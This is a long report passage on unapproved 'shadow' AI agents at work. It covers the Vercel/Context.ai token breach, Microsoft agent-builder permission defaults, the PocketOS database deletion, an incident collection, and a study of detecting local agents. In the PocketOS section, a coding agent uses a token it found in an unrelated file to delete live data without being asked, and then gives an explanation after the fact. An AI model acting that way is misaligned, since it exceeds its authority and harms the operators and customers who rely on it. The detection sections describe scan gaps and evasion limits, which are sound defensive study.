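Whether the Vercel employee had forgotten the connection has not been made public. Rauch wrote that the employee "was using" the product, and nobody has disclosed when they signed up. But Context.ai closed AI Office Suite in March, and closing a product's servers does not in itself cancel the permissions users gave it at Google. Agarwal (2026), in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You*, points out that a token often keeps working until someone revokes it, so it can outlast the user's dealings with the company that holds it.

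The grant also made Context.ai a supplier that Vercel had never chosen. According to Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach*, Context.ai had no contract with Vercel and was in no inventory of its suppliers, yet "the access was already approved". Vercel had approved it only in the sense that its settings let an employee grant the access. A purchasing department would normally have asked how Context.ai protected its users' tokens, and a contract could have required Context.ai to warn Vercel promptly of a break-in. Even then, Vercel might have heard nothing useful in March, because Context.ai did not yet know that the intruder had taken tokens.

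### Whether this was a shadow agent failure

AI Office Suite was probably a shadow agent at Vercel, since nobody has produced evidence of a review. The Hacker News reported that it was unclear whether Vercel had approved the employee's use of it. It is also unclear whether the employee ever had an agent act in the work account.

An outside attacker did the damage, and no account of the breach describes a harmful action by an agent. The employee had signed up for a finished service, and a better-behaved model would have made no difference. OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026) places the case in a database of AI incidents, but a calendar app with the same permissions and weak security could have caused the same breach. Blasco compared the breach to earlier ones involving the business-software companies Salesloft and Gainsight, and wrote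 that "none of this required a novel AI attack technique".

He still thought that agents made the problem worse. An agent that reads email, edits documents and arranges meetings needs broader permissions than an app that only shows a calendar, and the companies offering such agents are often young and inexperienced in security. The Vercel case is therefore good evidence about the access that employees give to agent services, but it provides almost no evidence about how often agents themselves make damaging choices.

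### Which control would have stopped it

**Limits on user consent** would have worked at the earliest stage of the breach. By default, Google Workspace users can grant any outside application access to their data, according to Harshawat's *Restrict App Access in Google Workspace*. An administrator can instead block all applications that the organisation has not reviewed. A middle setting, described by the compliance software company Secureframe, lets employees sign in to outside services with their work account but shares only basic details such as their name and email address. Either setting would have prevented the employee from granting "Allow All" permissions without an administrator's approval. Context.ai blamed Vercel's settings for allowing the grant. It had an interest in blaming Vercel, but its claim is consistent with Google's default. Vercel did not respond to the claim in its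 bulletin.

The effectiveness of these limits depends on how administrators handle employees' requests for exceptions. An administrator might well have approved all the permissions requested for a harmless-looking presentation tool, and the token would have been just as useful to the thief. Google also lets administrators approve an application for only specific kinds of data. An employee might get round the block by using a private account, but a token for that account would not have given access to Vercel's Workspace.

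**A review of existing grants** could have worked if it had come in time. Google gives administrators a list of the applications that users have authorised, and new ones typically appear within a day or two. But if reviews took place every three months, an attacker could have up to three months to use a new grant before anyone looked at it. The reviewer would also have had to identify Context.ai as a problem before March, when it was one of many small software companies with no known breach.

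**Better protection of stored secrets** would have helped at the last step of the attack. The attacker would still have got into the employee's account and Vercel's systems, but would have found far fewer readable passwords. Vercel already offered this protection. Its announcement, *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, explains that all variables were encrypted, but that the system could decrypt those marked sensitive only while building a customer's application. However, customers had to switch the protection on for each variable, and many people paste in a password without looking for another setting.

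Limiting consent is the control most likely to have stopped this attack, and most employers should probably start there. Vercel was in a different position because it kept passwords for other companies. Protecting those passwords by default would have helped its customers however the attacker got in, including through the malware that Rauch described.

### What the companies changed

Vercel announced on 20 April that new environment variables would be sensitive by default. A release of its command-line tool applied this default to live applications and their preview versions, with an option to turn it off. In July the company started hiding longer sensitive values in the logs it produces when building an application (Healey, 2026, *Build logs now redact Sensitive Environment Variable values*).

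By late August, Vercel had replaced the "sensitive" setting with a choice between two types, "Config" for ordinary settings and "Secret" for passwords and keys. Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types* also announced the end of a policy that let a team require every new variable to be sensitive, because the policy also applied to harmless settings. Having to choose a type should prevent many oversights, but a password that a developer labels "Config" is still readable.

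Google removed Context.ai's browser extension from its Chrome store on 27 March, more than three weeks before Vercel's announcement. It later deleted the account behind the application, according to Borecraft (2026). Google had already made strict consent settings more practical in August 2025 by letting employees request access to blocked applications, as a notice reposted in Devicebase's *Approval workflow for enterprise users to request access to unconfigured apps* (2025) shows.

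Context.ai informed the affected users in April. It also added encryption, monitoring and stronger separation to its remaining cloud systems, and it now sells only a version that runs on customers' own systems. Vercel's bulletin lists improvements to its product but does not say whether Vercel employees can still connect an unreviewed application to their work accounts.

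## Unreviewed agents on approved tools

The Vercel employee connected an outside service that the company had apparently never reviewed. Employees can also make unreviewed agents with low-code tools that their employer has approved. By Microsoft's count, most Fortune 500 companies had agents made with its Copilot Studio or Agent Builder by late 2025. Approved coding assistants can do more than anyone intended. In April 2026, one that was working on a test system deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company.

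### Five steps to a budget agent

Agent Builder is part of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot Studio has more features, and its agents can also start work on their own. A finance employee who spends hours answering managers' questions about their budgets could use either tool to build an agent that answers them instead.

1. **Instructions.** The employee describes the job in ordinary language, for example "answer managers' questions about this year's budgets and expense rules". Agent Builder sets up the agent from the description and suggests data sources.
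2. **Data sources.** The employee can link up to 100 files in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing documents, and upload up to 20 files from a computer. The agent can also draw on public websites, Teams chats and the employee's email.
3. **Connectors.** These link the agent to other systems, such as customer accounts or help-desk tickets. In Agent Builder, an administrator has to enable them first. In Copilot Studio, the employee can also add tools that do things, such as sending an email or adding a row to a table.
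4. **Sharing.** A new agent is private. The employee can send a link to named colleagues or create one that works for anyone in the organisation.
5. **Triggers.** In Copilot Studio, an event such as a new file or a set time can start the agent without anyone asking it anything. The employee might have it check every Monday for overspent budgets and email the managers responsible.

Under the default settings, the employee can share the agent without anyone else reviewing it. In a February blog post on common mistakes with such agents, Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a support worker who connects a help-desk agent to a company database, then switches off the login requirement, assuming that only colleagues will use the agent. Microsoft writes that security teams rarely get a signal when someone creates an agent like this. Copilot Studio shows the builder a warning about the missing login,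 both during building and at publication, but the builder has already decided that the agent is safe.

The post is based on what Microsoft's security staff have seen at customers, but it gives no figures for how common any of the mistakes are. It also promotes Defender, the Microsoft security product that searches for them.

### Whose access the agent uses

Whether colleagues can reach the builder's data through a shared agent depends on how the builder added it. Microsoft's documentation describes several different rules.

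| What the builder adds | Whose access counts | What a colleague can get |
|---|---|---|
| A link to a SharePoint file | The colleague's | Only what the colleague could open anyway |
| The builder's email | The builder's, for the builder alone | Nothing from the builder's mailbox |
| A file uploaded from a computer | Anyone's who can use the agent | The information in the file |
| A Copilot Studio tool set to the user's credentials | The colleague's | Only what the colleague's own account allows |
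| A Copilot Studio tool set to the builder's credentials | The builder's | Whatever the builder's account allows through that tool |
| A Copilot Studio trigger | The builder's, in the standard version | Possibly data or actions that need the builder's account |

Builders sometimes get the riskier setting for tools without choosing it. Microsoft's February post says that tools use the user's credentials by default, but also that "certain tools" default to the builder's.

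Microsoft recommends using the builder's credentials for low-risk jobs, such as finding the support team's phone number for a postcode. Other builders want the agent to work for people who lack access. Duffy (2026), posting on a Microsoft forum in January, wanted colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow, a system for handling IT requests, through Duffy's own read-only access. A coworker knew about the setting for the builder's credentials, and it solved the problem. Using this setting is sensible if the data is harmless, but by default the builder alone decides whether it is.

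For a long time, builders could not choose whose credentials a trigger used. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, a trigger can use only the builder's credentials, and an agent meant to run unattended must use them for all its other tools too. If the trigger is an incoming email, a stranger's message can start an agent that has the builder's access. On 30 July 2026, Microsoft began a public preview of triggers that run on the user's credentials.

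### A salary that the colleague could not look up

The finance employee keeps the annual budget in a spreadsheet in a SharePoint folder that only the finance team can open. One sheet lists everybody's salary by name, because salaries are the largest cost. The employee links the spreadsheet to the new agent and shares the agent with the head of marketing, who asks it how much of the marketing budget is left.

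The agent cannot answer because it searches SharePoint with the marketing head's permissions, which do not cover the folder. The safeguard is working properly, but it looks like a fault to the employee, who downloads the spreadsheet, uploads the copy to the agent and tries again.

Now the agent replies that marketing has $40,000 left, which is correct and useful. The marketing head then asks what the deputy head of sales earns, and the agent can answer $92,000, because the figure is in the same file. The original spreadsheet is still locked, and its permissions list only the finance team.

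The employee could add an instruction never to discuss salaries. That might work most of the time, but a cleverly worded question could get round it. Microsoft warns builders that anyone with access to the agent can also access the information in its uploaded files.

A firmer barrier would be a sensitivity label, a marking such as "Confidential" that controls what people may do with a file's contents. If the spreadsheet had a label that barred the marketing head from extracting its contents, the marketing head could see that the agent existed but not use it. But many ordinary spreadsheets have no such label.

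When sharing the agent with named people, the employee could instead have let Agent Builder give them permission to open the linked SharePoint files. The marketing head could then open the salary sheet directly, and would keep that permission even after losing access to the agent. This would leak just as much, but the file's list of permissions would show that the marketing head had access.

### When the builder leaves

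Microsoft warns in its February post that agents left running after their builder resigns often have outdated logic and connections. Microsoft's *[Copilot Extensibility] Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) announced a view that lists agents whose builders have left, with options to block or delete them. From October 2025, administrators could also give an agent a new owner, who can edit it and access the files the previous owner uploaded.

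Administrators can now run a rule that finds ownerless agents and reassigns each one to the former builder's manager. They see the list before the rule reassigns any agents. Microsoft notes that the rule works only for agents made with Agent Builder. Administrators must individually reassign Copilot Studio agents, which can run on triggers with nobody present.

Giving an agent a new owner also doesn't mean that anyone has reviewed it. If the finance employee left, the manager might receive an unfamiliar agent with the whole salary list inside it. The Monday check for overspending would be a bigger problem, because its tools use the former employee's credentials. If the manager reconnected the tools under their own account to keep the check running, the agent would have the manager's access, which may well be broader than the employee's was.

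### What the default settings allow

Since the autumn of 2025, Microsoft has given administrators more ways to restrict agents but has left most of them switched off.

In October 2025 Microsoft gave administrators a setting that controls who may share an Agent Builder agent with the whole organisation. The default is everyone, and Microsoft told customers that existing behaviour would not change. Choosing "No users" blocks only organisation-wide links, so employees can still share agents with colleagues by name. Agents that are already shared stay available.

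Builders can choose to have their agents reviewed. Microsoft's *Submit agent to the Agent Store from Agent Builder* (2026) describes a process, introduced from mid-May, in which an administrator approves an agent before it appears in the organisation's catalogue. Updates to the catalogue version need fresh approval. But the process is for agents that builders want everyone to find. The finance employee can instead send colleagues a link and keep changing the linked version at any time.

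The control over builders' credentials took longer. Microsoft first told customers it would be generally available on 30 October 2025, and later gave the date as 25 August 2026. According to both notices, the restriction is off by default. Builders can still choose either kind of credentials unless an administrator intervenes, according to Microsoft's documentation.

Administrators have a good reason to hesitate, because the restriction takes effect at once for every agent in the affected environment, a part of the organisation's Microsoft system with its own rules. People who use those agents have to sign in to each connected service. Agents that run on a schedule fail because nobody is there to sign in, so the restriction would stop the Monday budget check along with any dangerous agents. An administrator can limit the restriction to the environments with the most sensitive data, but has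 to know which agents run there.

Agents created from late August 2026 have more permissive defaults, according to Microsoft's *Agent Builder capabilities update*. They start with their capabilities enabled and access similar to that of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Builders can restrict these settings, but those in a hurry will probably leave them unchanged.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion of the company's database in a post on X on 25 April 2026, the day after it happened.

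According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a version of the system for testing changes before customers see them. The agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.

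To do this it needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give Railway commands. Railway deleted the volume, which held the live data, in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

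Crane then asked the agent why it had done this and published its answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This fits the events but is weak evidence of what caused them, because a model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, and that explanation may not match what produced the action. The request itself, which Crane and Railway both published, is firmer evidence.

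The answer also quotes one of the agent's rules, which prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program for tracking changes to code, and deleting a volume is not a git command, so the rule's purpose covered the deletion but its wording did not. Another rule was never to guess. Crane argues that such rules are only advice to the model and that the systems the agent connects to must enforce the limits.

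PocketOS had chosen Cursor and given it the task, so this was not a shadow agent in the usual sense. But nobody had approved using the agent on live data. Some people on social media said Crane had given it too much access. Information Age reports that Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." Both descriptions are accurate, because the agent worked on a machine where it could read the token, and an agent trying to solve a problem may use any credential it can read.

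### What Railway allowed and what it recovered

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave unrestricted access and could not be limited. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that the steps for creating a token had not made the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

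They agree that the API deleted the volume immediately. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

The volume's backups seemed to be gone too. Crane cited Railway's documentation, which states that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

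Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a post dated 27 April in which Crane announced the recovery. Abdelwahab explained that Railway also keeps off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Railway has an interest in presenting the outcome favourably, but Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane also said the data had been restored. PocketOS and its customers therefore had a few very bad days, but probably lost no data permanently.

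### Cyera's 188 cases

PocketOS also appears in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), the largest public collection of such incidents. It reports 188 cases between September 2023 and May 2026 in which AI systems harmed organisations without an outside attacker. Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, which sells software for preventing data loss and controlling what agents do.

They started with 7,246 publicly reported incidents from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and online discussions of software failures. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, filter them for relevance and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, including the 188.

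Agents most often caused damage by deleting data or code, as at PocketOS. This happened in 65 of the 137 cases with damage to systems, money or records, and most of those agents were coding agents that did not have to ask for confirmation. Another 30 cases involved disrupted services, 23 involved records or results that were silently wrong, and 19 cost money. In three separate incidents, an agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill of $47,000.

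It is hard to tell which cases the researchers counted, because their three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, a total of 218, not 188 or 344. Some examples fit the subject only loosely. In one, customer records from a Sears repair service were publicly accessible, apparently because somebody had misconfigured the storage or its access controls. In others, individual users reported that a coding agent had wiped their Windows drive or moved their cryptocurrency between accounts.

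The entry on PocketOS is also out of date. Halamish and Tokarev wrote on 28 May that some of PocketOS's data was permanently lost, a month after Crane and Railway reported that it had been recovered. If other entries also rely on the first news reports, the collection probably overstates some of the damage.

The collection also cannot show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many tasks they completed without trouble. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December. Coding agents were spreading quickly then, which would produce more accidents even if each agent had become safer, and people were probably also more inclined to post about accidents. Like the lists of spreadsheet disasters, the collection favours dramatic failures. An agent that reveals a salary to one colleague is unlikely to make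 the news, and the researchers expect exposed data and excessive access to be under-reported.

Dozens of people in the collection reported coding agents deleting things they should have left alone, so the PocketOS incident was not a one-off. The collection does not sort the cases by whether the employer had approved the agent, so it can't show whether unapproved agents do this more often than approved ones.

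### What would have prevented each harm

Approving the tools would not have prevented either harm, because the employer in the budget example and PocketOS had already accepted the products. Both could have refused the products, but they would then have lost all the useful work too.

A review of the individual agent would probably have protected the salaries if the reviewer had asked what was in the uploaded file and who would receive the link. The organisation would have to repeat the review whenever the employee added a file or shared the agent more widely. At PocketOS, a reviewer might easily have approved a well-known coding agent doing routine work on a test system. The token was in an unrelated file, so no description of the agent would have mentioned it. To find it, the reviewer would have had to search everything the agent could read for working credentials.

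Limits on access would have been more reliable in both cases. A suitable sensitivity label would have protected the salaries, and so would keeping them out of the budget file. An administrator could not have protected them by blocking builders' credentials in Copilot Studio, because that restriction covers tools and the employee had uploaded a file.

A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion either. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes are limited to a workspace, project or environment, not to one kind of action. PocketOS may have needed a token for the live environment to manage the domains of its live service, and that token might also have allowed the agent to delete the live volume. Storing the token where the agent couldn't read it would have prevented this deletion. A 48-hour delay wouldn't have stopped the agent from making the same mistake, but Crane contacted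 Railway's chief executive within ten minutes and could have cancelled the deletion.

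## How unapproved agents are found

An organisation can't review an agent, limit its access or shut it down until somebody finds it. Where to look depends on how the employee set it up. If an accounts clerk installed a ready-made product to send invoice reminders, it will be on the laptop's list of programs. If the clerk connected an outside service to their mailbox, the mailbox provider will have a record of the permission. If the clerk wrote a script, it may be noticeable only while it runs.

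### Five places to look

In the 2010s, Cisco found its customers' unapproved cloud services by examining **network traffic**. Security software checks the addresses that staff computers contact against a catalogue of known services, so it misses any application that isn't in the catalogue. According to Canale and Soulis, Microsoft's catalogue lists more than 31,000 applications and has categories for model providers and MCP servers.

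This works well for chatbots that people use in a browser. With agents, the log shows that a laptop contacted a model but not which program did so. The clerk's script and an approved application look the same if they use the same model. A laptop at home may not send its traffic through the company's network, and a model that runs on the laptop produces no outside traffic.

Encryption hides what staff send, but not the size and timing of the data, which can help identify the agent that produced it. Canale and Soulis cite a research system, AgentPrint, that identified agents from their traffic with an F1 score of 0.866 (the score combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Other researchers used similar clues to reconstruct 27% of AI assistants' responses, so a company that looked for agents this way could also learn what its employees were asking them.

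A list of **OAuth grants** shows which outside applications employees have connected to their work accounts, and with what permissions. At Vercel, such a list should have included Context.ai. When an agent runs entirely on another company's servers, the grant may be the only trace of it that the employer can find. But the list doesn't show what an application has done, or even whether it contains an agent. An agent that works through an employee's own login on a laptop may not need a grant.

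**Low-code platforms** keep the most complete records, because the vendor's system creates and runs the agents. According to Microsoft's *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)*, Defender detects all the custom agents an organisation has built with Copilot Studio. *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) describes a registry that also records each agent's owner, permissions, tools and use, in more detail for some platforms than for others. Security teams can also search for agents whose MCP tools run on the builder's credentials. In the budget example, though, someone would still have to open the uploaded spreadsheet to notice the salaries.

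An inventory of **installed software** can find ready-made agents by name, even when nobody is using them. It doesn't show whether anyone ever uses them, and it leaves out home-made scripts. Settings files add some detail, because many agents list their MCP servers there. Canale and Soulis report that the security company Snyk found at least one MCP server in about half of nearly 10,000 developer environments, and that some of these servers were missing from the central inventory.

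**Running processes** are the programs a computer is currently executing. Security software on a laptop can record who started a process, what other programs it started and which services it contacted. These records give the best chance of finding a home-made script, but much ordinary software also contacts services and runs commands. Continuous recording catches brief activity that an hourly check would miss, but it also collects far more data about everyone.

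### What Microsoft's products covered by late 2026

Microsoft sells tools for most of these places. Agent 365 provides the registry and the console where administrators manage agents. Defender looks for agents on computers, and Intune manages those computers and applies the organisation's rules to them. Microsoft put Agent 365 on general sale on 1 May 2026 at $15 per user per month.

At the launch, the search for agents on employees' computers covered only OpenClaw. Within weeks, Microsoft was advertising that it could find more than 20 agents on Windows and macOS, although its technical documentation from about the same time mentioned only Windows. These included Claude Code, ChatGPT's desktop program, the code editor Cursor and two agents related to OpenClaw. By late November the number was 40, according to *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre* (Nair, 2026),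 a post on a site for people who manage Microsoft systems.

Microsoft announced on 29 October in *Now generally available* (2026) that Defender's search for local agents had left preview. In August, Microsoft (2026) still labelled the administrators' page for shadow AI a preview.

Defender reports an agent's name, its MCP servers and settings such as "auto-approve", which lets the agent act without asking its user each time. Security teams can also see what the user's account can access, which is a reasonable first estimate of the damage the agent could do.

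Microsoft (2026) announced in November that customers had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May. The figure, like Microsoft's earlier telemetry, doesn't separate reviewed agents from unreviewed ones. When an administrator connects a cloud platform such as Salesforce, Databricks or Amazon Bedrock, Agent 365 copies that platform's agents into its registry. If a sales team opens its own account on one of these platforms without telling anyone, its agents stay outside the registry until somebody connects that account.

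Scalzi (2026), who writes for the security firm Compass Security, describes similar coverage in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*. Scalzi lists agents from Copilot Studio, Agent Builder and Microsoft's platform for professional developers, agents that other companies have built with Microsoft's kit, and coding and desktop agents on employees' devices, but warns that customers may not see all the features without the right licence.

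Home-made agents are the main gap. Defender looks for products on a supported list, and Canale and Soulis found no mechanism in Microsoft's documentation for detecting other agents. Microsoft's network controls might catch the clerk's script when it contacts a model, if the laptop has the necessary software. A newer Intune feature can cut a computer with an unapproved agent off from company data (Burgerhout, 2026, *Microsoft Ignite 2026*), but it probably wouldn't help here. KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents* describes the trigger as an installed app on a restricted list, and a script isn't an installed app.

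Defender counts each combination of user, device and type of agent as one agent, so a developer who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders has one entry. This keeps the list short, but if the company had approved the agent for only 14 of those folders, the entry wouldn't show that one was unapproved.

### Six layers of evidence and nine classes of agent

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program meant to find home-made agents as well as products. They described it in November 2026 in the same paper that models how fast shadow agents might multiply. They sort the evidence on a computer into six layers. On the test laptop, Claude Code left traces in all six, while a short Python script that imitated an agent left traces in only two.

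| Layer | Claude Code | Home-made script |
|---|---|---|
| Software identity: names, publishers and locations of programs | A program with Claude's name in its usual location | None (the program's name is just Python) |
| Runtime structure: what a running program starts and loads | Two Windows command programs | One Windows command program |
| Network: the services it contacts | Anthropic's model service | Anthropic's model service |
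| Installation: packages, extensions and installer records | A code editor extension, a package and a launcher | None |
| Configuration: settings, keys and data folders | Folders in the user's profile | None |
| History: traces of earlier use | The date of its last activity | None |

Both of the script's traces exist only while it runs. Windows may keep a record that Python ran, but thousands of harmless scripts would leave the same record.

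Canale and Soulis also divide agents and the software around them into nine classes. The last column of this table lists the layers where each class usually leaves its main traces.

| Class | Examples | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Codex CLI | All layers except installation |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | All except runtime structure |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor, Windsurf | All except runtime structure |
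| Agents and assistants inside other code editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | Network, installation, configuration |
| Programs that run models on the computer itself | Ollama, LM Studio | All six |
| Agentic browsers and browser extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Frameworks for building agents | CrewAI, AutoGen | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model in a loop and runs commands | Runtime structure, network |
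| Supporting software | MCP servers, automated browsers | Runtime structure, configuration |

The classes overlap. Claude Code can run inside another code editor and start MCP servers, so one employee's set-up may belong to three classes at once. Some entries, such as a program that only runs models, aren't agents by Canale and Soulis's own definition, but they are still worth finding because agents depend on them.

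### Behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis argue that security software can't catch unknown agents by their behaviour alone, although it often catches unknown malware that way, for example when a word processor suddenly starts running system commands. The pattern to look for would be an agent contacting a service, running a command, contacting the service again and so on.

They describe a running program *p* by two sets of features:

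x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

For a program *p*, β(p) is its behaviour, such as the programs it starts and the number, timing and volume of its connections. Its identity, ι(p), consists of its own names and addresses and those of the services it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b).

A detector that uses only behaviour, here the programs a script starts and the times it connects, cannot always distinguish an agent from ordinary automation. For example, an agent script might contact a language model every five seconds and pass commands to a shell, the program through which Windows runs typed commands. An ordinary script might start the same programs and connect at the same times, but contact the public index of Python packages instead. The detector must give both scripts the same result, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the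 ordinary script.

Canale and Soulis rightly call this statement trivial, but it matters in practice because a lot of the ordinary software on a developer's computer comes close to being a twin. For example, the package installer npm downloads code over an encrypted connection and runs installation scripts through a shell. Suppose 500 people at a company install packages on a given day and ten others run home-made agents. A rule that flagged them all would raise 510 alerts, and only about 2% of them would be correct.

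Canale and Soulis acknowledge a limit to their argument, which does not rule out a more sophisticated detector that uses behaviour an ordinary script may not share. For example, a model's answer usually arrives as a stream of small pieces, and an agent's next command tends to follow the end of the answer. AgentPrint's results on network traffic suggest that such clues are informative, so it remains open whether behaviour alone could be enough to identify agents in practice.

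A chat program and an agent may contact the same model, so the address alone doesn't show which of them can act. Agent Detector therefore reports a probable agent when a program both contacts a known model service and has started a shell or a similar program. It recognises services from a catalogue of 184 entries and can also identify 39 tools by their names and other marks.

### A test on one laptop

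Canale and Soulis tested the detector on 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 benign workloads. They ran the whole set on one Windows laptop, five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times with an administrator's.

The agents were short programs, and no language model directed them. Most contacted a real model service with an invalid key and sent a harmless command to a shell every few seconds. Such programs are a fair test of a detector that never reads what an agent sends. The components were an MCP server, a program that loaded a file named like software for running models, and a program that called a model but had no tools. Canale and Soulis scored these separately because they are AI software but not agents.

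Three of the benign workloads closely matched agents in the test. Five were ordinary developer tasks, such as downloading a package or building a program. The ninth was a script designed to trigger a particular false alarm in Agent Detector.

Three simpler detectors served as comparisons. The first matched only the names of known agent programs. The second, a narrow behavioural rule, flagged any Python process or similar script runner that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The third, a broad version of that rule, applied to every kind of program.

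| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) | Components flagged (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

These are the majority results from five runs with an ordinary user's rights. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation. They missed an agent that used a model on the same laptop and one that controlled a browser instead of a shell. The broad rule also flagged some of the laptop's everyday software: a code editor and Windows Explorer, which displays files and folders.

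Agent Detector got a perfect score, but it found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. With administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12 and missed one that worked on and off.

Canale and Soulis had also revised the detector after seeing its results on five of these cases. The original version raised a false alarm about the ninth benign workload. The corrected version missed all four agents whose model services shared internet addresses with unrelated websites, so they fixed that too. They report these changes and no longer treat the five cases as a fair test, which leaves eight agents and eight benign workloads that didn't prompt the changes.

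The choice of workloads also affects the comparison. Canale and Soulis built the three twins specifically to defeat behavioural rules. Without the twins, each rule would have flagged one of six benign workloads instead of four of nine. Even a score of 12 out of 12 is statistically compatible with a true detection rate of 74%, and that figure assumes the cases were a random sample of agents, which they weren't. The test is good evidence of how each method fails, but not of how often it would fail across a company's computers.

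A small check on real software was encouraging. On a laptop that Canale, one of the researchers, used for development, Agent Detector correctly reported the five AI tools present and the leftovers of three that Canale had removed. With administrator rights, it also found two background services that ran whether or not anyone was using their applications. An agent reported as "active" may therefore not be in use by an employee.

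### What a scan misses

The detector scanned each test agent within seconds of its start. In normal use it would scan only once an hour, and the gap between scans is its biggest weakness.

Canale and Soulis measured how often scans find an agent by running one that called a model every ten seconds and closed the connection between calls. Of 40 scans at random times, 15 (38%) found it. If an agent worked like this all day and each hourly scan had an independent 38% chance of finding it, eight scans would have about a 98% chance of finding it at least once. An agent that worked for only ten minutes a day would be much harder to find. An hourly scan would fall within those ten minutes on about one day in six, so the chance of finding the agent would be about 6% on any given day and about 73% over 20 working days.

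Some long-running agents are also hard to recognise because connection records contain numerical addresses, which many model services share with unrelated websites. The detector works out which service a program contacted from the names that Windows has recently looked up, but Windows discards these names within minutes. In an experiment with 12 connections that stayed open for six minutes, the detector could not identify any of them after 295 seconds. This problem doesn't affect services that publish addresses of their own.

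The detector can also miss agents that run very briefly, run in isolated environments on the same computer, or use model services missing from its catalogue. It covers only Windows computers that the company manages. Canale and Soulis designed it for employees who aren't hiding anything, and they accept that a determined user with full control of a computer can defeat it.

The catalogue needs constant upkeep, like an antivirus program's list of threats. During the project, Canale and Soulis found that one version lacked some of the addresses Anthropic publishes for its service, and that a folder they had treated as evidence of one GitHub product now belonged to another product too. Combining the hourly scan with continuous recording would fill some of the timing gaps, but they didn't test this.

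### Telling employees about the search

A program that checks every employee's computer each hour is a form of workplace monitoring, whatever its purpose. Agent Detector never reads prompts, conversations or the contents of files, and it records that a model key exists but not the key itself. A few weeks of hourly results would still show when a particular person tends to use an agent.

Canale and Soulis discuss Europe's rules on monitoring employees, which are among the strictest. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, an employer would usually justify monitoring by its legitimate interest in keeping its systems secure. Consent is a poor basis, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. The employer must collect no more than it needs and tell employees what it collects. It must also formally assess the effects of monitoring that is likely to put employees' rights at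 high risk, and Canale and Soulis advise companies to assume that this applies. In France, an employer must tell employees about a device before using it to collect personal information about them. Employers there with at least 50 staff must also consult the works council before introducing such monitoring.

The employer can choose whether to alert people when a scan finds an agent. During Microsoft's search for local agents, "end users are not notified or affected", according to the company's deployment guidance, quoted by Canale and Soulis. Microsoft Defender does show users a message when it blocks a prompt injection attack on a local agent, but the message is about the attack, not company policy.

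Agent Detector instead opens a window that lists the agents it has found, marks each one as approved or not and links to the company's policy. The employee has to tick a box to close the window, and the detector logs the acceptance. An earlier version of the default text included a sentence saying that employees remained responsible for anything an agent did on their computer, but Canale and Soulis removed it because it could misstate the law in some countries.

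Research on earlier shadow IT found that people break rules they don't know about. In those cases, there is a strong case for sending the employee a notice, because they may only need to learn that an approved tool exists and whom to ask. A silent scan identifies the employee only to the security team, so the employee may first hear about the policy in a meeting with a manager.

Notices also have drawbacks. Every false alarm interrupts somebody who has done nothing wrong. The current version reappears at every scan while an unapproved agent is present, which could mean eight times in a working day, and people who see it that often will soon tick the box without reading it. A notice would also warn the rare employee who is using an agent to steal data, so an investigation of suspected theft may need to run without notices. Canale and Soulis didn't test whether notices change what employees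 do.

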